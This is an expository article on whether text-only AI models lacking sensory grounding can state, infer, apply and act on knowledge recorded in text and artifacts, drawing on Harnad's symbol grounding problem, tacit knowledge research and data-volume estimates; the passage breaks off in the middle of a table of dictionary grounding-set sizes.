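# Can AI Systems Without Grounded Concepts Use the Knowledge Recorded in Language and Artifacts?

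## What are grounded concepts, and what does it mean to access recorded knowledge?

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, *grounding* is the connection between a symbol, or a state inside a mind or machine, and the thing in the world it is about. The word "knife" is about knives, and researchers in several fields disagree over what makes it so. The disagreement began to matter in practice when developers started training AI systems on text. People record much of what they know in books, manuals and drawings, and some of it in the objects they make. A system that has learned only from the writing has never seen or held a knife, and researchers disagree about whether it can still use what the writers knew.

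The dispute over whether thought depends on the senses is much older than computers. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) contrasts Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume, who tied human thinking to the senses, with Plato and Descartes, who held that the intellect can work without them. People who argue about language models repeat much of this dispute, often using the same words in different senses.

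### Symbols and concepts

A *symbol* is a token that stands for something by convention, such as a written word or a hand signal. The word "knife", for example, does not look like a knife. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, follow an old tradition in distinguishing the symbol from the object (the knife in the drawer) and from the concept that a person applies to the object. They also warn that programmers use the word "symbol" differently. In a program, a symbol is an item that the machine manipulates according to rules, and it need not mean anything to the machine.

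A *concept* is an internal representation that a thinker or system uses to sort things, draw inferences and guide action. Someone with the concept of a knife can pick one out from among the spoons, expect it to cut, and take it by the handle. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, distinguishes the representation from the information a thinker stores with it, which he calls a "conception". A cook and a six-year-old can share the concept of a knife while their conceptions differ enormously. The distinction is useful here because text supplies a lot of the information that goes into conceptions, such as that knives have edges, that carbon steel rusts, and that a blunt blade slips on a tomato. This leaves open whether a system that has absorbed thousands of such facts has a representation that is about knives.

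Many theorists add that concepts must recombine freely. Someone with the concepts of knife, ice and bluntness can think of a blunt knife made of ice without ever having come across one. Shea also ties concepts to deliberate conscious thought. For machines, the word has to be used more loosely, to cover any internal state that plays the same role in sorting, inferring and guiding action, whether or not the machine is conscious.

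### Sensorimotor and referential grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) found five notions of grounding in the literature and complained that researchers often conflate them. Two of the five cause most of the confusion.

A symbol or state has *referential grounding* if it is about a particular thing, however the link arose. The name "Paris" and a street map of Paris both have it. *Sensorimotor grounding* is grounding that a system acquires through its own perception and action. A player's concept of a football has it because it connects to the look of the pitch, the sound of the ball and the movement of kicking.

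A person can refer to something without having sensorimotor grounding for it. Someone who has never been to France and asks the price of a ticket to Paris is asking about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor links don't secure reference by themselves either. Linking the word "football" to a stored image of a football connects one internal state to another, and something must still make the image represent footballs. So a model that has never seen a knife lacks sensorimotor grounding for "knife", but concluding that its word "knife" is about nothing requires an extra premise about how reference works, and philosophers' theories of reference disagree about that.

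The remaining notions of grounding appear less often. Relational grounding ties words to other words, as "bachelor" is tied to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. Epistemic grounding links expressions to entries in a store of facts. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives relational grounding a large role in language models. On its account, if a model's states are about anything, it is because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in the relations among the words.

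Some authors use "grounding" in senses beyond these five. Nunes and Antunes treat it as a process in which an agent updates its picture of the world by experiencing the situations where a symbol is relevant. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define it as assigning symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. They distinguish it from *embodiment*, which they define as presence in physical space. So one author can claim that intelligence needs grounding and another can deny it without their disagreeing about any machine.

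"Sensing" is also ambiguous. Chalmers distinguishes three elements in it: input from outside, a certain kind of experience, and a picture-like form of representation. If input alone is enough, a language model's stream of text could count as a minimal kind of sense. The usual notion of sensorimotor grounding excludes text because the letters k-n-i-f-e relate to knives only by convention, whereas light reflected from a knife carries information about its shape whatever language anyone speaks.

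### The symbol grounding problem and embodied cognition

The *symbol grounding problem* is the problem of how symbols can mean anything to a system that defines them only by other symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, posed it for the rule-based programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to their shape and left the interpretation to people. For example, a stock-control program might hold the entry KNIFE, 12. The clerk knows what the entry is about, but the program would run just as well if someone replaced every KNIFE with X17. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the meanings in people's heads, and compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Modern language models compute with long lists of numbers instead of discrete symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that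 an analogous problem arises for those numbers.

*Embodied cognition* is a family of theories according to which thinking depends on the body's systems for perceiving and acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes their shared idea as the view that the body, or its interactions with the environment, constitutes or contributes to cognition in ways that require a new framework for studying it. On this view, an organism's body limits which concepts it can acquire. In one well-known version, thinking of a lake partly consists of reactivating the visual, auditory and motor states from earlier encounters with lakes. Researchers call these representations *modal*, and call word-like representations, which keep no trace of the senses, *amodal*. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) describes a hybrid view, in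 which people use both, as the most widely accepted today.

Theories in this family vary in strength. Weaker ones hold that people need senses to develop concepts, while stronger ones hold that sensory states are part of what a concept is. Chalmers calls this the difference between causal and constitutive grounding. He also separates claims about human thinkers from claims about every possible thinker, and only the second kind applies directly to machines. Pointing out that every computer has a body of metal and silicon does not answer these theories. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, grant that all intelligent systems have bodies in that minimal sense and ask whether the body plays a substantive role in the intelligence.

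### How a text-only model learns

A *text-only model* is a language model that has learned only from text, and not from images, sound or physical interaction. Text here includes computer code and tables of measurements as well as prose.

Such a model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units connected in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each connection has a strength, called its *weight*, and that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

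After reading the first six words of "Hold the blade at a shallow angle", a model might give "angle" a probability of 0.2. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Here the penalty is 1.61. An algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, and shifts them all slightly. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69. This stage of training consists entirely of repeating these steps. GPT-3 and PaLM, two text-only models from OpenAI and Google, have more than 100 billion weights each, and their developers trained them on hundreds of billions of words.

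Because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, the procedure pushes their vectors close together. "Knife" should end up nearer to "scalpel" than to "Tuesday", even though no one has labeled the words with their meanings. Developers usually then add a stage in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. For a text-only model, this stage also consists of text and scores.

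The model never receives light, sound or the resistance of an object. In the prediction stage, it also never takes an action and receives the result, because the text is complete before training starts. It gets the sentence about the blade, but not the bench or the particular knife that the writer had in view. Many writers chose their words with the object in front of them, so the model's contact with knives, if "contact" is the right term, comes entirely through other people's contact with them.

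### Models that receive more than text

A *multimodal model* has learned from text together with images, sound, video or robot data. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one common method for images. Developers collect many pictures with captions and train the model to predict whether a given picture and caption belong together. Through this training, the model learns to give related pictures and captions nearby vectors. It can therefore connect a photograph of a knife to the word "knife" without going through other words. But it has material from perception without the action that usually accompanies perception in animals. It did not point the camera, and it cannot turn the knife over to see the other side.

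Models trained with tools also learn by acting. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that senses and acts on an environment in a continuous loop, and they stress that the environment can be digital. A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again fits this definition. When developers use *reinforcement learning*, they reward the attempts that succeed, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A model trained this way has done something close to handling files and web pages, but it has had no such experience with knives. For that, developers have to connect a model to cameras and a mechanical arm, as they do in robotics systems such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists beside language models.

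The leading models of 2026 process more than text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, although some of the audio and video was included as transcripts or captions. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output. The launch announcement credits both reinforcement learning and prediction, and ranks the model first at operating a computer.

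When GPT-6 Astra correctly describes the look of a worn blade, we can't tell from the answer alone whether the description came from sentences or from photographs. Evidence about what text can provide has to come from models trained only on text, or from pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. Many text-only models are old and small by current standards, so when one tested without a matched counterpart fails, the cause may be its size rather than its lack of images.

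### Four kinds of access

"Using" recorded knowledge can also mean several things. Harnad listed what people can do with the things around them: tell them apart, manipulate, identify and describe them, and also produce and respond to descriptions of them. A system could do the last two entirely in words, but manipulating a thing requires contact with it. People can use a written source in a similar range of ways. Suppose a manual for kitchen knives gives these instructions: soak the whetstone; hold the blade on it at 15 degrees; stroke the edge along the stone until a burr, a thin lip of metal, forms on the far side; turn the blade over and repeat; finish with light strokes on a finer stone.

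*Stating* is reporting what the source contains. The system answers "15 degrees" when asked for the angle, and "when the burr appears" when asked when to turn the blade over. It succeeds if its answers match the manual however the questions are phrased, and if it admits that the manual gives no soaking time when asked for one. Reciting the whole passage is weak evidence of even this ability, since a photocopier can also reproduce the passage.

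*Inferring* is working out what the source implies but does not state. For example, if the blade measures 40 mm from edge to spine and is held at 15 degrees, the spine should sit 40 × sin 15°, or about 10 mm, above the stone, ignoring the blade's thickness. If no burr has formed after fifty strokes, the cook is probably holding the blade too flat and grinding the metal behind the edge. Success means reaching the right conclusion, and reaching a different one when the premises change. At 20 degrees, for instance, the spine should sit at about 14 mm. Both inferences also draw on knowledge from outside the manual, of trigonometry in the first case and of how edges wear in the second, so a failure may come from a gap in that knowledge.

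*Applying* means using the source to solve a problem it was not written for. Suppose a carpenter with only this manual wants to sharpen a chisel, which slopes on one side and is flat on the other. Following the manual exactly would grind a second slope onto the flat side and spoil the tool. A good plan is to sharpen the existing slope at its own angle, often about 25 degrees, until the burr appears, then lay the flat side fully on the stone to remove it. A plan succeeds if the chisel is sharp after someone carries it out. The tester has to consider who does this, because an experienced carpenter will correct a bad plan without mentioning it.

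*Acting* is carrying out the knowledge in the physical world. The system sharpens a real knife on a real stone, and succeeds if the knife tore paper before and now slices it. It must also succeed with knives and stones it hasn't practised on. The result must depend on the manual too. An electric sharpener produces a good edge without access to any manual, so a fair test would change the angle in the instructions and check whether the angle on the blade changes with it. Failure is harder to interpret here than in the other three, since a clumsy gripper can make a system fail even if it would have passed every test in words. Acting also depends the most on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words or cannot. For example, the manual leaves out how hard to press.

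The four are not successive levels, each requiring the one before. Many cooks keep their knives sharp but could not name the sharpening angle, and a cook with arthritic hands may plan the sharpening perfectly but be unable to do it.

A record can also exist without words. A knife is a *functional artifact*, an object that someone made to do something, and its edge preserves some of what the maker knew. A person with a protractor can state the angle of the grind. If the edge is thin and acute, they can infer that the maker meant the knife for slicing and not for chopping bone. They can then apply that finding to the design of another blade, or act on it at the grindstone.

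## How much of human knowledge is recorded in words?

Some knowledge survives only in the objects people made, such as knives. Researchers can at least estimate how much people wrote down. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough for training language models, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They use a rule of thumb that a token is about 0.8 of an English word, so the central estimate is about 240 trillion words.

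The Harvard Library collection described in *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) has 1,075,899 digitized volumes and between 248 and 311 billion tokens of scanned text. The public stock of text is about a thousand times larger. Developers typically train a model on a small part of that stock, from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

There is more private writing than public writing. In rough estimates for 2024, the blog Educating Silicon put stored email at 1,200 trillion tokens and stored instant messages at 650 trillion, compared with 21 trillion for every book ever published, 1 trillion for academic articles and 0.2 trillion for patents. Most language is never written down. The blog estimates that people produce about 150 trillion tokens a day, nearly all in conversation, and have produced about 4 million trillion since 1800.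 On these figures, the usable public text is less than 0.01% of what people have said and written since then.

Any of these numbers could be off by a factor of two or more. Educating Silicon assumes 90,000 words per book, or about 120,000 tokens, but the Harvard volumes average at least 230,000 tokens. If the Harvard volumes are typical, the world's books hold more than 40 trillion tokens instead of 21 trillion.

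### Why tokens do not measure knowledge

Token counts measure the length of text, not how much knowledge it contains. If ten thousand websites copy the same instructions for sharpening a knife, the copies add tokens but no knowledge. FineWeb, a widely used collection of English web pages, has 15 trillion tokens, but Educating Silicon estimates that removing all the duplicates would leave only 3 or 4 trillion. Wrong instructions also add as many tokens as right ones. Even for the same text, the count depends on the software that splits it into tokens, which is why the Harvard total is a range.

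The 300 trillion figure measures how much useful training developers can get out of public text, rather than how much people know. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Over the next two years, researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than books and papers do, which multiplied the estimate by about five. They also found that a model can go through the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five.

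Bits measure how hard a text is to predict, so they discount repetition, but they don't measure how much knowledge the text contains. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per character. A random string of letters carries 4.7 bits per character, because nobody can guess the next letter, yet it contains no knowledge. A false message can also be as hard to predict as a true one.

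Nobody therefore has a figure for the share of human knowledge that is in text. But researchers can use bits to compare how much information reaches people through language with how much reaches them through the senses.

### How fast people speak, sense and act

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) reports that speech in all 17 languages studied conveys about 39 bits per second. The researchers calculated this rate by multiplying the information in a syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second. According to the CNRS summary, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 bits (equivalent to a choice among 32 syllables) and 8 bits (a choice among 256). Speakers of languages with less information per syllable compensate by talking faster. To reach 39 bits per second, they need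 almost 8 syllables a second at 5 bits each, compared with fewer than 5 at 8 bits each.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior in general runs at about 10 bits per second. Their standard example is a good typist, who types two words a second, or 10 bits at five characters per word and one bit per character. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so they take in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second, and so is recognizing objects, at 30 to 50. Ten is therefore a rough figure for rates between 5 and 50, but even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses deliver.

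Zheng and Meister calculate that each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The eye compresses this signal before it reaches the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. Even if strong stimuli drive each fiber to 50 pulses per second, and each pulse carries 2 bits, the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million bits per second for a human retina, which experimenters scaled up from measurements of 875,000 for a guinea pig's.

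### A child's eyes and a model's training text

Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years, uses rates like these to argue that text contains too little information to learn the world from. In the version reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has already taken in about as much through vision alone. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his conclusion that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text."

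LeCun assumes the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Multiplying the seconds by any rate in bits per second and dividing by eight gives the total in bytes.

| Rate assumed | What the rate describes | Total over 16,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion bits/s | Cone cells of one eye | 1.2 × 10^16 bytes |
| 100 million bits/s | Upper limit for one optic nerve | 7 × 10^14 bytes |
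| 10 million bits/s | Output of one retina, scaled up from guinea pigs | 7 × 10^13 bytes |
| 10 bits/s | Human behavior | 7 × 10^7 bytes (about 70 megabytes) |

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. At nearly five bytes per token, that is also about 7 × 10^13 bytes, so LeCun's rough equality holds at 10 million bits per second. But the comparison depends heavily on that rate. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an older version of the calculation, in which LeCun assumed 20 million bytes per second from the two eyes together and the child received 50 times as much data as the largest models. The later version assumes about 1 million bytes per second.

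Counting the child's input at the 10 bits per second estimated for behavior would shrink the total to about 70 megabytes, but the text should then be discounted too. At Shannon's one bit per character, the training text for Llama 3 contains about 9 × 10^12 bytes of information. That is more than 100,000 times the child's total, and it would still be far more if three quarters of the text were duplicates.

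Which count is fairer depends on how much children learn from sights they could never report or act on. Zheng and Meister think it is very little. They discuss an experiment in which researchers raised kittens surrounded by painted vertical stripes, which partly rewired the kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edge orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning that change perfectly takes log2(180/40) bits, or about two. Since the same statistics hold all over the visual field, the brain needs to learn them only once. By this reasoning, even a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

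But the kitten example is about the orientation of edges. It doesn't show that a child needs only a few bits to learn how a full glass tips over, or what thousands of objects look like from behind. The behavioral rate is also defined narrowly. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the typed text, so it adds nothing to a typist's rate, but pressing a blade slightly harder on a whetstone changes the edge. Xie and Alanwar report a similar objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement.

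Redundancy is a problem for the high totals. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 4.5 gigabytes at 10 million bits per second and learns almost nothing from it. LeCun grants that video is redundant but replies, in the notes that Le copied, that learning by prediction needs redundancy. A system can learn to predict one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. He is right about that, but the reply weakens the argument from bytes. If video is useful because it is redundant, a large total doesn't show how much a child has learned, and the argument has to rest on what video contains that text lacks.

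The comparison is quite different when counted in words. According to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a child has encountered roughly 100 million words by age 13, while the small text-only models tested there had processed the equivalent of 230 billion. The larger of them could pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 80 percent of the time. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the human figure at about 350 million words by college age and warns that such comparisons can mislead, because people encounter words in a rich context while models receive only the words. Sight and action may supply what a child's few words leave out, or the brain may learn more from each word, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

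### What people know and do not write down

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. He also coined the term "tacit knowledge" for this kind of knowledge.

Putting a face into words can even make it harder to recognize. Xie and Alanwar describe a large replication in which people watched a video of a crime, and some of them then described the culprit's face. Describing it immediately reduced correct identifications in a later lineup by 4 percentage points, and describing it after 20 minutes reduced them by 16 points. Languages also differ in what they make easy to say. Speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and name smells as consistently as colors. English speakers tend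 to name the source instead, as in "like coffee". A transcript of speech also leaves out the tone of voice, which may be how a listener knows that the speaker is joking.

In the best-known study of tacit knowledge in science, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from published papers alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one, and talking to someone who knew the papers but had never built the laser was not enough. One obstacle was that the lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. A physicist who didn't know this could follow the circuit diagram exactly and still build a laser that did not work.

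These were competent physicists reading papers in their own field, so the study is good evidence that the papers were not enough. It is weaker evidence that words could not have been enough, because once someone knows about the wire, they can record it in one sentence. Research papers still leave out many details like this. Xie and Alanwar cite a test in which AI agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning research. The agents succeeded 57.4 percent of the time with the papers and 64.4 percent with packages that also preserved the failed attempts and raw evidence.

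Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they want to keep it secret, think everyone knows it, or haven't noticed that it matters. The short wire is an example. *Somatic* tacit knowledge can be written down, but the limits of the human body and brain stop people from using the written version. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but no rider can work through the equations in time to avoid falling off. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. A cyclist in city traffic has to know when a driver's glance means "go ahead", and this differs between cities and changes over the years.

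The three kinds of tacit knowledge raise different problems for a text-only model. More text can fill relational gaps, because one writer may have spelled out what another took for granted. Somatic limits come from the human body, so a machine that could calculate fast enough might follow rules that are useless to a cyclist, provided that someone had written them down. Collective knowledge is the hardest to get from a fixed collection of text, because the practices involved keep changing after the text is complete.

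### Could people write all of it down?

Collins held that bodily skill can in principle be explained. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, disagrees, using the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose blade never dulls. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the previous stroke, which depends in turn on the wrist. On Collins's view, a person can't process all these variables in time. Cheng says that no list of rules can capture the skill, however long it gets, because each variable depends continuously on all the others, while language and rules are made of separate pieces.

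Cheng supports this with the history of *expert systems*, programs popular in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. Modern language models do far more than those programs did, and Cheng infers that rules cannot express whatever the models can do that the programs could not.

Neither argument fully establishes Cheng's conclusion. Newton's equations describe the motion of the planets in a few lines, even though the planets also influence one another continuously. The butcher example rules out only a short list of if-then instructions, which is one way of writing something down. The history shows that the rules engineers wrote were inadequate, but it is little evidence about all the rules they might have written. A language model is a finite list of numbers, so its abilities are in a sense written down, although nobody can read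 them off the list. The arguments do support a more modest conclusion, that a skill can have a complete description that no person could learn from. For a model trained on text, the practical question is what people have written, and butchers have written very little about how they move their wrists.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers can now use language models to test how much of a concept gets across in words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model send a concept to another. Suppose the concept is "the joke ends with a surprise". The sender works from a written description and marks each joke in a set yes or no. The receiver sees the jokes and the marks but not the description, and writes its own description of the rule. The sender then applies both descriptions to new jokes, and the experimenters measure how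 much one set of marks reveals about the other. They don't compare the wording of the two descriptions, because a receiver can pick up words that sound right without being able to apply the rule.

A poor result might only mean that the original description was bad. The experimenters therefore built descriptions out of short phrases, keeping a phrase only if it improved the result. They used a method from ecology to estimate how many useful phrases their search had missed. If most phrases turn up only once, many others probably remain unfound, but if the same ones keep turning up, few do. For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as "the text contains a question mark".

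They tested 1,270 concepts from eight fields, including humor, fiction, peer review and patents, on pairs drawn from 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion weights. For each concept they plotted how well it got across against the ability of the models. The concepts fell into three classes:

- 321 concepts already get across about as well as the simple rules. They tend to depend on one spot in the text, like the set-up and punchline of a joke.
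- 884 get across better as the models improve, and the curve is still rising for the best models in the panel. Many of these depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is consistent.
- 65 level off below the yardstick. Compared with the rest, more of them depend on who wrote the text and for whom, such as a community's in-jokes or a comedian's persona.

The figure of 884 is a forecast, since a rising curve can still flatten. The result for the other 65 concepts is better supported. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, also fell short of the yardstick on all 65, and giving receivers 90 marked examples instead of 30 made no difference. Spangher and colleagues connect the 65 with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. That connection fits only some of them, since about 15 (23 percent) fall into the category of identity and social groups.

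People do not necessarily find the same concepts difficult as models do. The experimenters searched for studies of how well human judges agree and found them for 37 of the 65 concepts. People agreed moderately or well on 28 of the 37 (76 percent). For example, their agreement on whom a dark joke is aimed at was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also agreed poorly on many of the concepts that get across between models or are improving. Of the 679 such concepts with human studies, people agreed poorly on 53 percent, including how funny a joke is.

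The 76 percent is suggestive, but the people and the models worked from different material. The people who agreed about the targets of dark jokes saw memes, and those who agreed about parody watched television scenes, while the models had only text. The transmission score is also imperfect, because two models that share the same wrong rule will score well. All the concepts were standards for judging writing, and Spangher and colleagues say they do not know whether the results would hold for facts or procedures.

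A companion study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of people's taste fits into stated criteria. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million real-world verdicts on them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. They built three kinds of predictor for 42 tasks. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the checks and written criteria together captured at least 85 percent of what the directly trained model could predict. In humor, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61 and 85 percent. The shortfall tended to be larger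 in fields where more people took part in the judging.

The researchers avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge because they have ruled out only some of the other explanations. Whatever the gap consists of, a language model learned it from texts and verdicts. Editors may be unable to say what makes a story gripping, but a model can learn the pattern in their choices without anyone stating the rule. So people's writing and choices may still reveal what they have failed to put into words.

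Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had a model state the unstated rules that expert tutors follow. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They compared the resulting guide with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. To test the guides, they had 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics write replies to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, people without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview guide scored 0.43 below, and those with GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts.

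GPT-4o also did the scoring in the main analysis, which could favor advice it had written, although the results held up with other models as judges. Its guide improved on the interview guide mostly in how caring the replies were, and the two did not differ reliably in usefulness. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end on an encouraging note, while the interview guide mentioned encouragement only as one of ten options. The experts could have said more about encouragement, so this was relational tacit knowledge, like the length of the wire in the laser.

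## Why would using recorded knowledge require grounded concepts?

Written knowledge is useful only to a reader who can understand the words. Several researchers have argued that a system can't understand them unless it has perceived or handled some of the things they describe. Some of these researchers conclude only that the words would mean nothing to the system. Others add that the system would eventually give bad answers, which experiments can test.

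### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad's dictionary example has two versions. In the version he called difficult, someone who already speaks another language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each string of characters they look up leads only to more characters, so they never reach anything they understand. In the version he thought impossible, the learner has no first language. He considered this second version closer to the position of a program that only manipulates symbols.

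The argument runs as follows:

1. A definition explains a word only to someone who understands the words in the definition.
2. A dictionary defines its words using other words in the same dictionary.
3. Someone who starts out understanding none of the words can therefore never learn one by looking it up.
4. People do understand words, so they must have learned some of them in another way.
5. That other way is learning to recognize, through the senses, the things that the words name.
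6. A system that has only symbols cannot do this, so its symbols mean nothing to it.

The conclusion about looking words up is hard to dispute, but the assumption that definitions and the senses are the only two ways to learn a word is weak. Codebreakers and scholars of ancient scripts have worked out the meanings of unknown symbols without either. Harnad answered that they rely on a first language and on knowledge of the world, such as what an enemy government is likely to be writing about, though he granted that they also use statistics on how often words occur. His answer explains how human codebreakers succeed, but it doesn't show that a learner with far more text and only the statistics would fail to work out any meanings.

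Harnad extended the argument beyond dictionaries in a footnote, where he wrote that the task would be just as impossible for a learner with the whole of Chinese literature, including all its computer programs. He gave no separate argument for this. Unlike a dictionary, a literature contains millions of descriptions of actual events, so some of the patterns in its words come from patterns in the world. How much a learner could recover from those patterns is partly a mathematical question.

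Even if the dictionary argument succeeds, it is about meaning, not performance. Harnad says in another footnote that symbol grounding is a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If a symbol system did everything its builders wanted, they would have no reason to require its symbols to mean anything to it. Harnad suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but the dictionary argument doesn't rule out an ungrounded system that states, infers and applies what a manual contains.

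It also had a narrower target than the better-known argument it grew out of, John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese following rules for matching characters with characters, and replying so well that people outside the room think a Chinese speaker is inside. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle argued against neural networks as well as the rule-based programs that Harnad had in mind.

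Harnad's proposed solution includes a neural network that receives the same input as the eye, gets feedback on its guesses, and learns which features distinguish horses from everything else. This grounds the word "horse", and "stripes" can be grounded in the same way. The word "zebra" then inherits its grounding from the words that define it, so someone who has never seen a zebra can recognize one from the description "a horse with stripes". A text-only model is also a neural network, but it has learned from sentences about horses rather than the sight of them, so it isn't the system Harnad proposed.

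### How many words would need grounding?

If "zebra" can inherit its grounding, so can many other words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) formulated this as the mathematical problem of finding how many words a reader must already know to learn all the rest from definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues computed this number for four English dictionaries.

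They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. They ignored words with a mainly grammatical role, such as "a" and "with". A word is *definable* from a set *U* if every word in its definition either belongs to *U* or is itself definable from *U*. *U* is a *grounding set* if Def(*U*) ∪ *U* = *V*, where Def(*U*) is the set of all words definable from *U* and *V* is the whole vocabulary. Someone who knows the words in a grounding set can learn all the others by looking them up in the right order.

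Here is a toy dictionary with six words:

| Word | Definition | Words it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| animal | a horse or anything like it | horse |
| horse | an animal to ride | animal, ride |
| ride | to be on a horse | horse |
| stripe | a line on an animal | line, animal |
| line | a stripe on anything | stripe |
| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |

"Zebra" does not help define any other word, so a reader never needs to know it in advance. Removing such words until every remaining word helps define another produces what the researchers call the *Kernel*. Here the Kernel is the other five words, which define one another in circles. "Horse" and "animal" form one circle, "horse" and "ride" another, and "stripe" and "line" a third. A reader who knows none of the words in a circle can't learn any of them from definitions alone, so a grounding set must include at least one word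 from every circle.

No word belongs to all three circles, so a reader who knows only one word cannot learn the rest. Knowing "horse" and "stripe" is enough. The reader can learn "animal" and "ride" from "horse", "line" from "stripe", and "zebra" from "horse" and "stripe" together. "Horse" and "line" work equally well, so a dictionary can have more than one smallest grounding set. "Horse" and "animal" do not work, because the reader still cannot learn "stripe" or "line", which are defined by each other.

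Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found these sizes for the real dictionaries, counting only the first meaning of each word as a given part of speech:

| Dictionary | Words analyzed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
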